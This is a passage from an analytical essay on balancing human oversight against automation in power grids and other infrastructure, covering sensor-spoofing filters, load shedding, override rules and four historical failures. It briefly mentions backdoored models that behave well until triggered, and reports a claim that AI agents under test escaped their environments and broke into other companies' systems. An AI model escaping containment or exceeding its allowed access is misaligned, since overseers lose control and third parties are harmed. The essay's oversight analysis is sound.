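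|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.58 m | 4.18 m | Rejected |
| 105 | 3.40 m | 4.00 m | Allowed |
| 30 | 3.10 m | 3.70 m | Allowed |

The filter doesn't have to detect whether anyone has falsified the gauge, but it fills the tank more slowly than necessary if the level really is 3.1 metres. The range of possible levels also widens by 0.6 metres each hour without a new measurement. If the tank must also stay above 1.0 metre, the range becomes as wide as the gap between the limits after about five hours, and then no inflow is safe for every possible level. Somebody has to measure the tank by hand before then. Under the stricter rule, a decision that had to be right within eight minutes can therefore wait several hours.

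Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, prove a general version, extending earlier work on linear systems. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and can falsify the readings of up to s sensors in any way, but can't switch to other sensors later. The filter computes every state that would fit the readings if at most s sensors were compromised. If the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s are removed, the number of possible states is finite. If they still determine it after any 2s are removed, the filter can identify the true state.

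If the tank's two gauges show 3.0 and 3.7 metres and one of them may be false, either level is possible, so any action has to be safe at both. A third gauge would show which reading is accurate by agreeing with it, but the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls two of the three. The guarantee also requires a safe action to exist at every step, and after five hours no safe action remains for the tank.

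Tan and colleagues tested the filter only on a simulated vehicle. It may be too slow to compute for larger systems, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) calls finding the possible starting states difficult. If any five of 100 sensors may be giving false readings, there are about 75 million combinations to consider.

### Why stopping is not always safe

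Closing the inlet prevents the tank from overflowing, but the town keeps drawing water. The level falls from 3.7 metres to the 1.0-metre minimum in four and a half hours, so stopping the inflow is safe for only that long, and somebody has to take another action by then.

Other systems can't stop at all. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can come to rest, while an aeroplane needs a safe circle to fly and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. A power grid is like the aeroplane, because supply and demand must stay balanced at all times.

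The rescue manoeuvre can be dangerous in the wrong situation. The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. If the navigation unit were faulty, a recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. A similar rule for a grid would stop protection from acting on sensors known to be faulty, but an attacker could then disable the protection by faking a fault. For each piece of equipment, engineers have to decide whether it is worse for protection to act on faulty data or to be disabled by a faked fault.

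### Learned load shedding

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers traditionally choose the loads in advance, based mostly on the network's layout. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which choosing loads in advance can backfire.

In an instability attack, the attacker uses a measurement from one part of the grid to manipulate another, creating a feedback loop that destabilizes the system. Tackett and colleagues simulated two such attacks on a standard network with 14 connection points. Disconnecting the same load stopped one attack and made the other worse. A fallback tested for ordinary emergencies can therefore fail during an attack that engineers didn't consider.

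An alarm first checks for growing oscillations. A trained classifier then uses ten seconds of measurements to predict whether each load is safe to disconnect. An operator or another program chooses which loads to disconnect, and can also consider how important each one is to customers.

The simulations produced 12,808 usable cases, 2,561 of them used for testing. Disconnecting the load would have restored stability in 599 of the test cases, or 23%. When the classifier labelled a load safe, it was right 95% of the time, and it found 68% of the safe options. It therefore labelled roughly 430 loads safe, about 20 of them wrongly, and missed about 190 safe options. Its overall accuracy was 92%, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 77%, so the 95% figure is more informative. Tackett and colleagues deliberately accepted more missed options to avoid wrongly calling a load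 safe. For some attacks, there was no single load whose disconnection would have restored stability.

A human operator will probably be too slow to approve or veto disconnecting the load. According to Tackett and colleagues, the systems that collect data for control centres usually update too slowly to respond to these attacks, so emergency responses typically have to happen locally. But they don't specify how soon the load must be disconnected, so it isn't clear how much time an operator would have.

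Pre-authorised limits are better suited to decisions that cannot wait. Tackett and colleagues trained the classifier on the assumption that only one load would be disconnected, since losing one is like a normal outage while losing many could destabilise the grid. If five substations each ran their own copy and each disconnected 40 megawatts, the grid would lose 200 megawatts when 40 might have been enough. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the general difficulty that when several controllers act independently, engineers have to check how their actions interact as well as whether each one is safe. The substations could take turns, but coordinating them requires a communication network that the attacker may also be using.

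The safety filter from the tank example is hard to apply here, because predicting the effect of disconnecting a load requires a model of the attacker's hidden feedback loop. A filter could still reject choices that would overload a line or cut power to a hospital.

The evidence has other gaps. Tackett and colleagues didn't test falsified sensors, which they acknowledge as a weakness. They found that the alarm detected the attacks they tested, but they don't report a false-alarm rate. If attacks are as rare as in the earlier example, most alarms could be false, and each false alarm might disconnect customers unnecessarily. On this evidence, a utility could use the classifier to find weaknesses in its existing load-shedding plans, but letting it open breakers by itself would be premature.

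### When the operator and the machine disagree

Two safeguards that are each sensible can still cause a disaster if nobody has decided which one takes priority. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the air traffic controller intervened only 43 seconds before the impact. He told the Tupolev to descend, but the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

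The German investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic service and the Tupolev's crew. They also found international rules on responding to TCAS ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators concluded that pilots must always follow a TCAS instruction, even when it conflicts with air traffic control. *Investigation Report May 2004*, a passage of their report copied to a pilots' forum, explains that checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid the other aircraft.

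The International Civil Aviation Organization now also puts TCAS instructions ahead of air traffic control, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot training site. But a clear rule doesn't guarantee that people follow it. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* concerns a near-collision between an Airbus A319 and a business jet on 10 June 2011. A summary posted by Squawk7777 (2013) says that one crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed air traffic control instead. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

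Some systems can let operators override automatic actions. Auto GCAS pilots, for example, can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. But TCAS coordinates two aircraft, so a pilot who deviates from its instruction undermines the other crew's manoeuvre. Load shedding is similar if the actions at neighbouring substations depend on each other. In such cases, cancelling one action may make the others harmful, so operators should probably not be able to override the automatic scheme until it has finished.

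A rule that people must always follow the machine also helps an attacker. In the simulator study described earlier, pilots usually followed four or five false TCAS instructions before they reduced its alert level. A utility can decide in advance when staff should stop following the machine. For instance, if a separately wired meter contradicts two automatic disconnections in a row, the shift supervisor could switch to a specified fallback. The operator then doesn't have to work out during the emergency whether the scheme is under attack.

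### The joint guidance of December 2025

The voluntary guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies covers several of these arrangements. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning physical safety around the equipment.

The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend points for human intervention, which can be triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state. For example, if an AI proposes starting a pump at a tank level of 1.5 metres instead of 2.0, the existing rule could stay in force until an engineer approves the new one. The pump would still start automatically within seconds, but the engineer would have days to consider the change.

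Under the guidance, owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies quoted earlier doubt the reliability of language models, so they say these models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. Under this judgement, a language model could still summarise maintenance reports, provided that nobody uses the summary to decide whether equipment is safe. The agencies make no equally firm judgement about reinforcement-learning controllers or trained predictors, although these are more likely to act on equipment.

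The agencies' guidance leaves fast decisions largely unresolved. It advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, partly because of delays in the AI. But a person adds delay too, and the guidance doesn't explain how a person should intervene when there are only ten seconds to act. It sets no minimum time for human review and no rule for what takes precedence when the operator, the AI and the protection system conflict.

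The thresholds for reverting could also miss an attack if they are based on the AI's own inputs and outputs. A drop in performance may reveal a model that has drifted, but a backdoored model performs well until the attacker uses the trigger. The agencies suggest alternative sensors, which would help if the attacker can't reach them. Guidance for every sector can hardly set limits in seconds or megawatts, so each industry would have to set its own.

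### Reviewing, tightening and withdrawing limits

Limits go out of date as the equipment, the AI and the likely attacks change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular reviews with vendors, operators and governance boards. They also want owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs under a distinct identity, so that investigators can't confuse the AI with a person or another machine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest tracking how often a safeguard intervenes, how much it changes the command, and whether it acts only near the boundary.

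If a filter rejects two in 1,000 proposals one month and 30 the next, the AI may have drifted, the equipment may have changed, or somebody may be falsifying data. Widening the filter's limit would reduce rejections in all three cases without solving the problem. A year with no rejections could mean that the AI is excellent or that the limit is too wide to catch anything. Engineers can find out which by feeding harmful proposals to a copy of the filter in a simulator.

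Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening it. A shift operator might be allowed to cut a controller's limit from 150 megawatts to 50 immediately, while an increase would require a new study and a second engineer's signature. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose smaller safety margins for low flying, but a pilot can usually see the ground, whereas a grid operator who raises a limit during a shift may be relying on falsified data.

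Authority can also expire. If a permission lapses after six months unless an engineer renews it, the AI goes back to recommending actions without anyone having to notice that the permission is out of date. The agencies advise owners to specify in their contracts when owners can disable AI features, which matters if a vendor has built the AI into the equipment.

If the AI is easy to switch off, attackers could stage false alarms until the operators do so. The fallback therefore has to be good enough to run for days, and the utility should practise using it for that long. Engineers should find out what caused the alarms before restoring the AI's authority, even if the alarms have stopped, because an attacker can stop them at any time.

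## Weighing speed against oversight

Every human check takes time, including finding out what caused an alarm. If a power line is heating up while someone investigates, the delay can do harm. A utility therefore has to compare the harm a check prevents with the harm the delay causes.

### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose an AI recommends actions and a person checks each one before it goes ahead. Checking is worthwhile if

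p × c × H > D

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the person catches, H is the harm avoided each time, and D is the cost of waiting. The utility pays D for every recommendation, good or bad, but benefits only when the person catches an error.

Suppose an uncaught error causes harm (H) of 100 and checking a recommendation costs (D) 2, in thousands of euros or any other unit. If the person checking catches 60% of errors, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2 / (0.6 × 100), or 3.3%. If an attacker has manipulated the readings the person relies on and the catch rate drops to 10%, the error rate has to be above 20%. At an error rate of 5%, checking 1,000 recommendations costs 2,000 in both cases, but it prevents 3,000 of harm at the 60% catch rate and only 500 at the 10% rate.

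People also reject good advice. If they wrongly reject a share f of the good recommendations, at a cost of G each time, the condition becomes

p × c × H > D + (1 − p) × f × G

The table shows the error rate above which checking is worthwhile if people reject 5% of good advice.

| Cost of rejecting good advice | Person catches 60% of errors | Person catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 20% |
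| 20 | 4.9% | 27% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 47% |

The last row may be closest to the case of the overloaded line. If the overload is real, rejecting the remedy can do as much harm as accepting a false one.

Both the catch rate and the harm from waiting depend on how long the check takes. In the earlier example, the operator had six minutes to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy. Waiting does little harm during those minutes, but afterwards it can do as much harm as losing the line. The next table uses invented numbers and an error rate of 5%.

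| Length of check | Errors caught | Cost of waiting | Net benefit per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 minutes | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| 8 minutes | 65% | 6 | −2.75 |

The one-minute check has no net benefit, and the eight-minute check is worse than no check. Shortening the check from four minutes to two reduces the loss from delay by 1 but prevents 1.5 less harm. A manager who shortens a check to save time can therefore reduce its net benefit.

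The formula treats one loss of 10,000 as equal to 100 losses of 100. A utility might reasonably give the single large loss more weight, especially if people could die, and that would justify more checking than these thresholds suggest.

### How an attacker changes the calculation

An attacker can change every term in the formula. Falsified inputs raise the AI's error rate, which makes checking more worthwhile, but operators who don't know about the attack have no reason to check more. False readings on the operator's screen lower the catch rate. The attacker can also wait for a hot evening when a parallel line is out for repair, so that an error does 1,000 units of harm instead of the usual 100.

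An attacker can create false urgency by making the decision window look shorter than it is, which exaggerates the risk of waiting. Suppose a line carries 1,150 megawatts, which the operator's rules allow for 15 minutes. An attacker makes the screen show 1,400 megawatts, which the rules allow for only five minutes. Shifting generation would take more than five minutes, so the operator may disconnect the line immediately without diagnosing the problem.

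In the formula, the operator now believes the loss from waiting is 20, when it is still 2. With a catch rate of 60%, the threshold for checking appears to rise from 3.3% to 33%. Skipping the check then looks sensible even to an operator who suspects that a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. If the operator does check, hurrying probably lowers the catch rate, as the timer did in the puzzle experiment described earlier.

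Operators therefore need independent evidence of the deadline as well as the problem. Physical limits can sometimes provide it. The water in the tank from the earlier example can't rise more than five centimetres a minute, so a gauge that jumps from 3.0 to 3.9 metres in one minute must be wrong. The flow on a power line can jump instantly, so an operator would need a separately wired meter to confirm how much time is left. Neither method helps if the attacker creates real urgency by tripping a line.

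Average error rates are misleading because an attacker can cause errors in the cases where they are missed and do severe harm. The following invented example covers 1,000 recommendations, ten of them made during an attack.

| | Ordinary conditions | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 990 | 10 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 100% |
| Errors a person catches | 60% | 10% |
| Harm from each missed error | 100 | 1,000 |
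| Total harm from missed errors | 396 | 9,000 |

Averaged over all 1,000 recommendations, the error rate is about 2%, the catch rate 59.5% and the harm 109. The expected total harm from missed errors is nearly 9,400, but multiplying these averages gives only about 880.

Checking only the ten recommendations made during the attack would prevent 1,000 of harm at a cost of 20. Checking every recommendation would lose money, because it would prevent 1,594 of harm and cost 2,000. A calculation from the averages would also miss the benefit of selective checking, because it estimates that each check prevents about 1.3 of harm and costs 2.

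Nobody knows in advance which ten cases are attacked, but a warning sign can narrow the search. Suppose two separately wired meters disagree in eight of those ten cases and in 50 of the others. Checking those 58 cases costs 116 and prevents about 830 in harm. The attacker will try to keep the meters in agreement, so at least one must be a meter the attacker can't tamper with.

### Four failures and the time people had

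Official investigations of two blackouts and two market failures show how much time people had and what they did with it. The four events provide evidence about awareness, delay and automatic stops, but little about how people respond to manipulated advice, because none was an adversarial attack on an AI system.

| Case | Time available | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | About 40 minutes after the first key line failed | Operators didn't know their alarms had stopped |
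| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | 24 seconds from the first major loss of generation to separation from neighbouring grids | The collapse was faster than manual switching |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | About 45 minutes of faulty trading | No automatic stop, and staff misdiagnosed the fault |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About 13 minutes of falling prices | An automatic pause of five seconds |

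The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the utility's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. The control system generally kept collecting valid measurements, but operators didn't know the alarms had stopped and took the silence to mean nothing had changed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about failing servers and restarted one at 15:08, but didn't confirm with the control room that the alarms worked again.

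The grid was in a reliable state until 15:05, when FirstEnergy's major lines began to fail after touching overgrown trees. By about 15:46, the only action that might have prevented the blackout was cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrollable cascade began at 16:06. MISO, the regional organisation that should have warned FirstEnergy, was without its own analysis tools for most of the afternoon. One of its analysts had corrected a data error but forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

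The 40 minutes after 15:05 exceeded the 30 that grid rules allowed for making the system secure again, but the time was of little use to the operators because they didn't know they needed to check. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect that their alarms had failed. Phone calls gave them independent evidence, but they discounted it because it conflicted with the outdated information on their screens.

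The case is good evidence for monitoring the monitoring system, and for a rule that someone must investigate when an outside report conflicts with the screen. It also gives some support to automation, because the task force found that FirstEnergy had no adequate automatic scheme for disconnecting customers when voltage fell in the Cleveland-Akron area.

The Iberian blackout developed slowly, but the final collapse was very fast. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. Later the grid began to oscillate. The operators' countermeasures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Spain uses shunt reactors to lower the voltage, and operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors'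 capacity was connected. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and couldn't do so in time.

At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 1,655 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

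Automatic protection didn't save the grid either. The problem was excessive voltage, and both countries' defence plans disconnected customers, which tends to raise voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. ENTSO-E also found that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the system's needs.

Faster switching might not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that its reactors worked correctly but can't replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations failed to provide. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this explanation. According to pv magazine, the ENTSO-E panel divided responsibility among the operator, the generators and the regulations. The panel also found that operators couldn't see in real time how far the generators' voltage support fell short.

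No one could have checked and approved a remedy during the final 24 seconds. The case supports automatic voltage control with settings that people have examined beforehand, and better use of the two hours before the collapse. It doesn't show that the control needs machine learning. After an interim report in October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

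Losses can grow quickly when people have to find a fault while the automation keeps running, as happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders even after customers' requests had been filled. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

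Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building in one account, but the monitoring screen showed neither the account's limit nor a warning. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

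Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but hadn't linked it to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic stop would probably have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to understand the fault. Stopping was also relatively safe, because a broker can disconnect from the market while staff investigate, whereas a grid operator usually can't disconnect the grid.

In the flash crash, automation did stop. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the value of the American stock market. The program adjusted its selling to the volume of trading over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%, and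 buyers' waiting orders were less than 1% of their level that morning.

The exchange's software then automatically stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Individual shares continued to fall in other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values.

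Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, and CME Group (2010), the company that runs the exchange, urged regulators to require them in all markets. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it. Five seconds may also be too short at other times. A committee advising regulators thought the pause had worked well but might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

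The case supports using a simple automatic action that gives people time to respond, even before anyone has judged the cause. Infrastructure operators can do the same when a process can safely wait, such as a batch of payments or a planned change to a pump's settings, but they can't pause the flow of electricity while they decide what to do.

### Three policies

One policy is to require a person to approve every consequential action. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro holds this view about attacks. For infrastructure, CISA and its partner agencies come closest, advising limits on AI's active control without a human in the loop. The UK Ministry of Defence has a looser principle. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) describes it as keeping humans ultimately accountable for an AI's actions, whether they supervise it, override it or make the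 final decision.

The best argument for human approval is that it limits how quickly things can go wrong. If someone at Knight had approved one order every five seconds without reading any of them, only 540 would have gone out in 45 minutes. A person can also refuse for a reason that nobody thought to write into a rule, which is valuable against attackers, who look for harmful actions that the rules allow.

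But people can't properly check every action at the speed some systems need. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that rubber-stamping combines the delay of human review with the risks of having none. It gives the non-AI example of Microsoft's "digital escorts", people employed in the United States to enter changes that engineers in China had prepared for government computer systems. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, according to press reporting cited in the article. In the cost formula, rubber-stamping reduces the catch rate almost to zero, while the cost of waiting remains.

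Supporters of human approval can reply that the utility should slow the process down or give the AI a smaller task. The Cipher Brief accepts this as one honest solution. It works for a maintenance plan, and perhaps for a network change planned a day ahead, but not for a fault that equipment must clear in 80 milliseconds.

Another policy lets AI act within limits that people set beforehand. Mark Roorda defends this kind of advance control for weapons, and Hobbs and colleagues describe engineering methods for it. The Cipher Brief supports removing human approval from some cyber defence decisions, provided the rules distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

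Limits are useful partly because, as noted earlier, engineers have months to set them. The automatic check also takes very little time. With harm still at 100, a filter that catches only 40% of harmful actions, with a loss from delay of just 0.01, is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.025%. A person who catches 60%, with a loss from delay of 2, is worthwhile only above 3.3%.

The most serious objection is still that limits can fail in situations nobody foresaw. The Iberian defence plans, for example, activated automatically but addressed the wrong problem.

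Organisations may also fail to maintain their limits. In 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Expiring permissions and regular reviews, described earlier, make such failures less likely, but the same organisation has to carry them out.

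A stricter policy is to keep learned systems out of fast control altogether. CISA and its partners support a narrower version that would keep only language models out of safety decisions. Grid protection already comes close to the full version, because its fastest equipment follows fixed logic.

The policy makes most sense where people have no time to correct an error. If they can't catch any errors, safety depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each error does. Engineers can test a short fixed rule much more thoroughly than a large neural network, and a fixed rule has no training data for an attacker to poison. Conventional methods may also be enough. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the recommended improvements as possible with current technology, and none of the main ones in the panel's briefing requires machine learning.

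Fixed logic can fail in unfamiliar situations, and it also reacts to false data. In the load-shedding simulations by Tackett and colleagues, a fixed choice of load could backfire, while the trained classifier often identified loads that were safe to disconnect. A complete ban would give up this advantage, but so far the advantage has been shown only in simulations without falsified sensor data, which are weak evidence for giving a learned system control of circuit breakers.

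A utility can also combine the last two policies. A learned model could propose protection settings for the next day, engineers could check them that afternoon, and fixed logic could apply them within milliseconds. This gives people time to question the model's proposals. But the settings could still be wrong if the grid changes overnight, and engineers might miss bad settings if they checked them against poisoned forecasts.

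### Do faster attacks require faster defence?

Supporters of automation argue that attackers using AI will leave no time for human approval. The Cipher Brief argues that AI can find and exploit software weaknesses within minutes, but a person needs longer to review each response, so a defender who waits for that review will lose to an attacker who doesn't.

The article cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first observed use in an attack. This average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The clock's creators expect the average to fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

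Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which supplies equipment to utilities, writes in Power Magazine that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an intrusion. He points to recent incidents in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

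This evidence is a good reason to speed up software updates and containment, but it is much less useful for judging how quickly utilities must operate physical equipment. The clock doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to reach a substation from an office computer, or to cause physical damage from there. A faster attacker also doesn't make a transformer overheat sooner once the overload has begun. Simonovich mainly recommends installing updates faster, dividing networks into separate sections, restricting each account's access and keeping backups. Utilities can do most of this before an attack, without an AI making decisions in seconds.

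Automatic containment is easier to justify for an ordinary computer than for physical equipment because a mistake costs less. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that immediate action prevents, and W the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without waiting for a person is better than doing nothing if

q × H > (1 − q) × W

Suppose H is 100 in both of these cases. Isolating an office computer by mistake does 1 unit of harm, because an employee can't work until someone reconnects it. Disconnecting a substation by mistake does 50 units, because thousands of customers lose power. Isolating the computer is worthwhile if at least about 1% of alarms are real, but disconnecting the substation is worthwhile only if more than 33% are.

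In the earlier example of rare attacks, about 1% of alarms were real. That is roughly the break-even point for isolating the office computer and far too low to justify disconnecting the substation. With a tenth as many false alarms, the share rose to 9%, which is well above break-even for the computer but still too low for the substation.

Physical actions are also harder to undo. Staff can usually reconnect a computer within minutes, while the Iberian grid took many hours to restore. Disconnecting a power line, even briefly, can shift power onto other lines and overload them before anyone reconnects it.

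Some computers are so closely tied to the equipment that isolating them has physical consequences. When FirstEnergy lost two servers in 2003, its operators' screens sometimes took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, and the software that automatically adjusted its power stations stopped working. A security program that isolated those servers because of a false alarm could cause the same problems. An attacker who knew about the program could trigger it to blind the operators.

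A utility could classify its computers in advance by what depends on them. Security software might isolate an office laptop immediately, but isolate a control-room server only when a tested replacement is already running. If there is no replacement, the decision should go to someone who knows what the operators would lose without the server.
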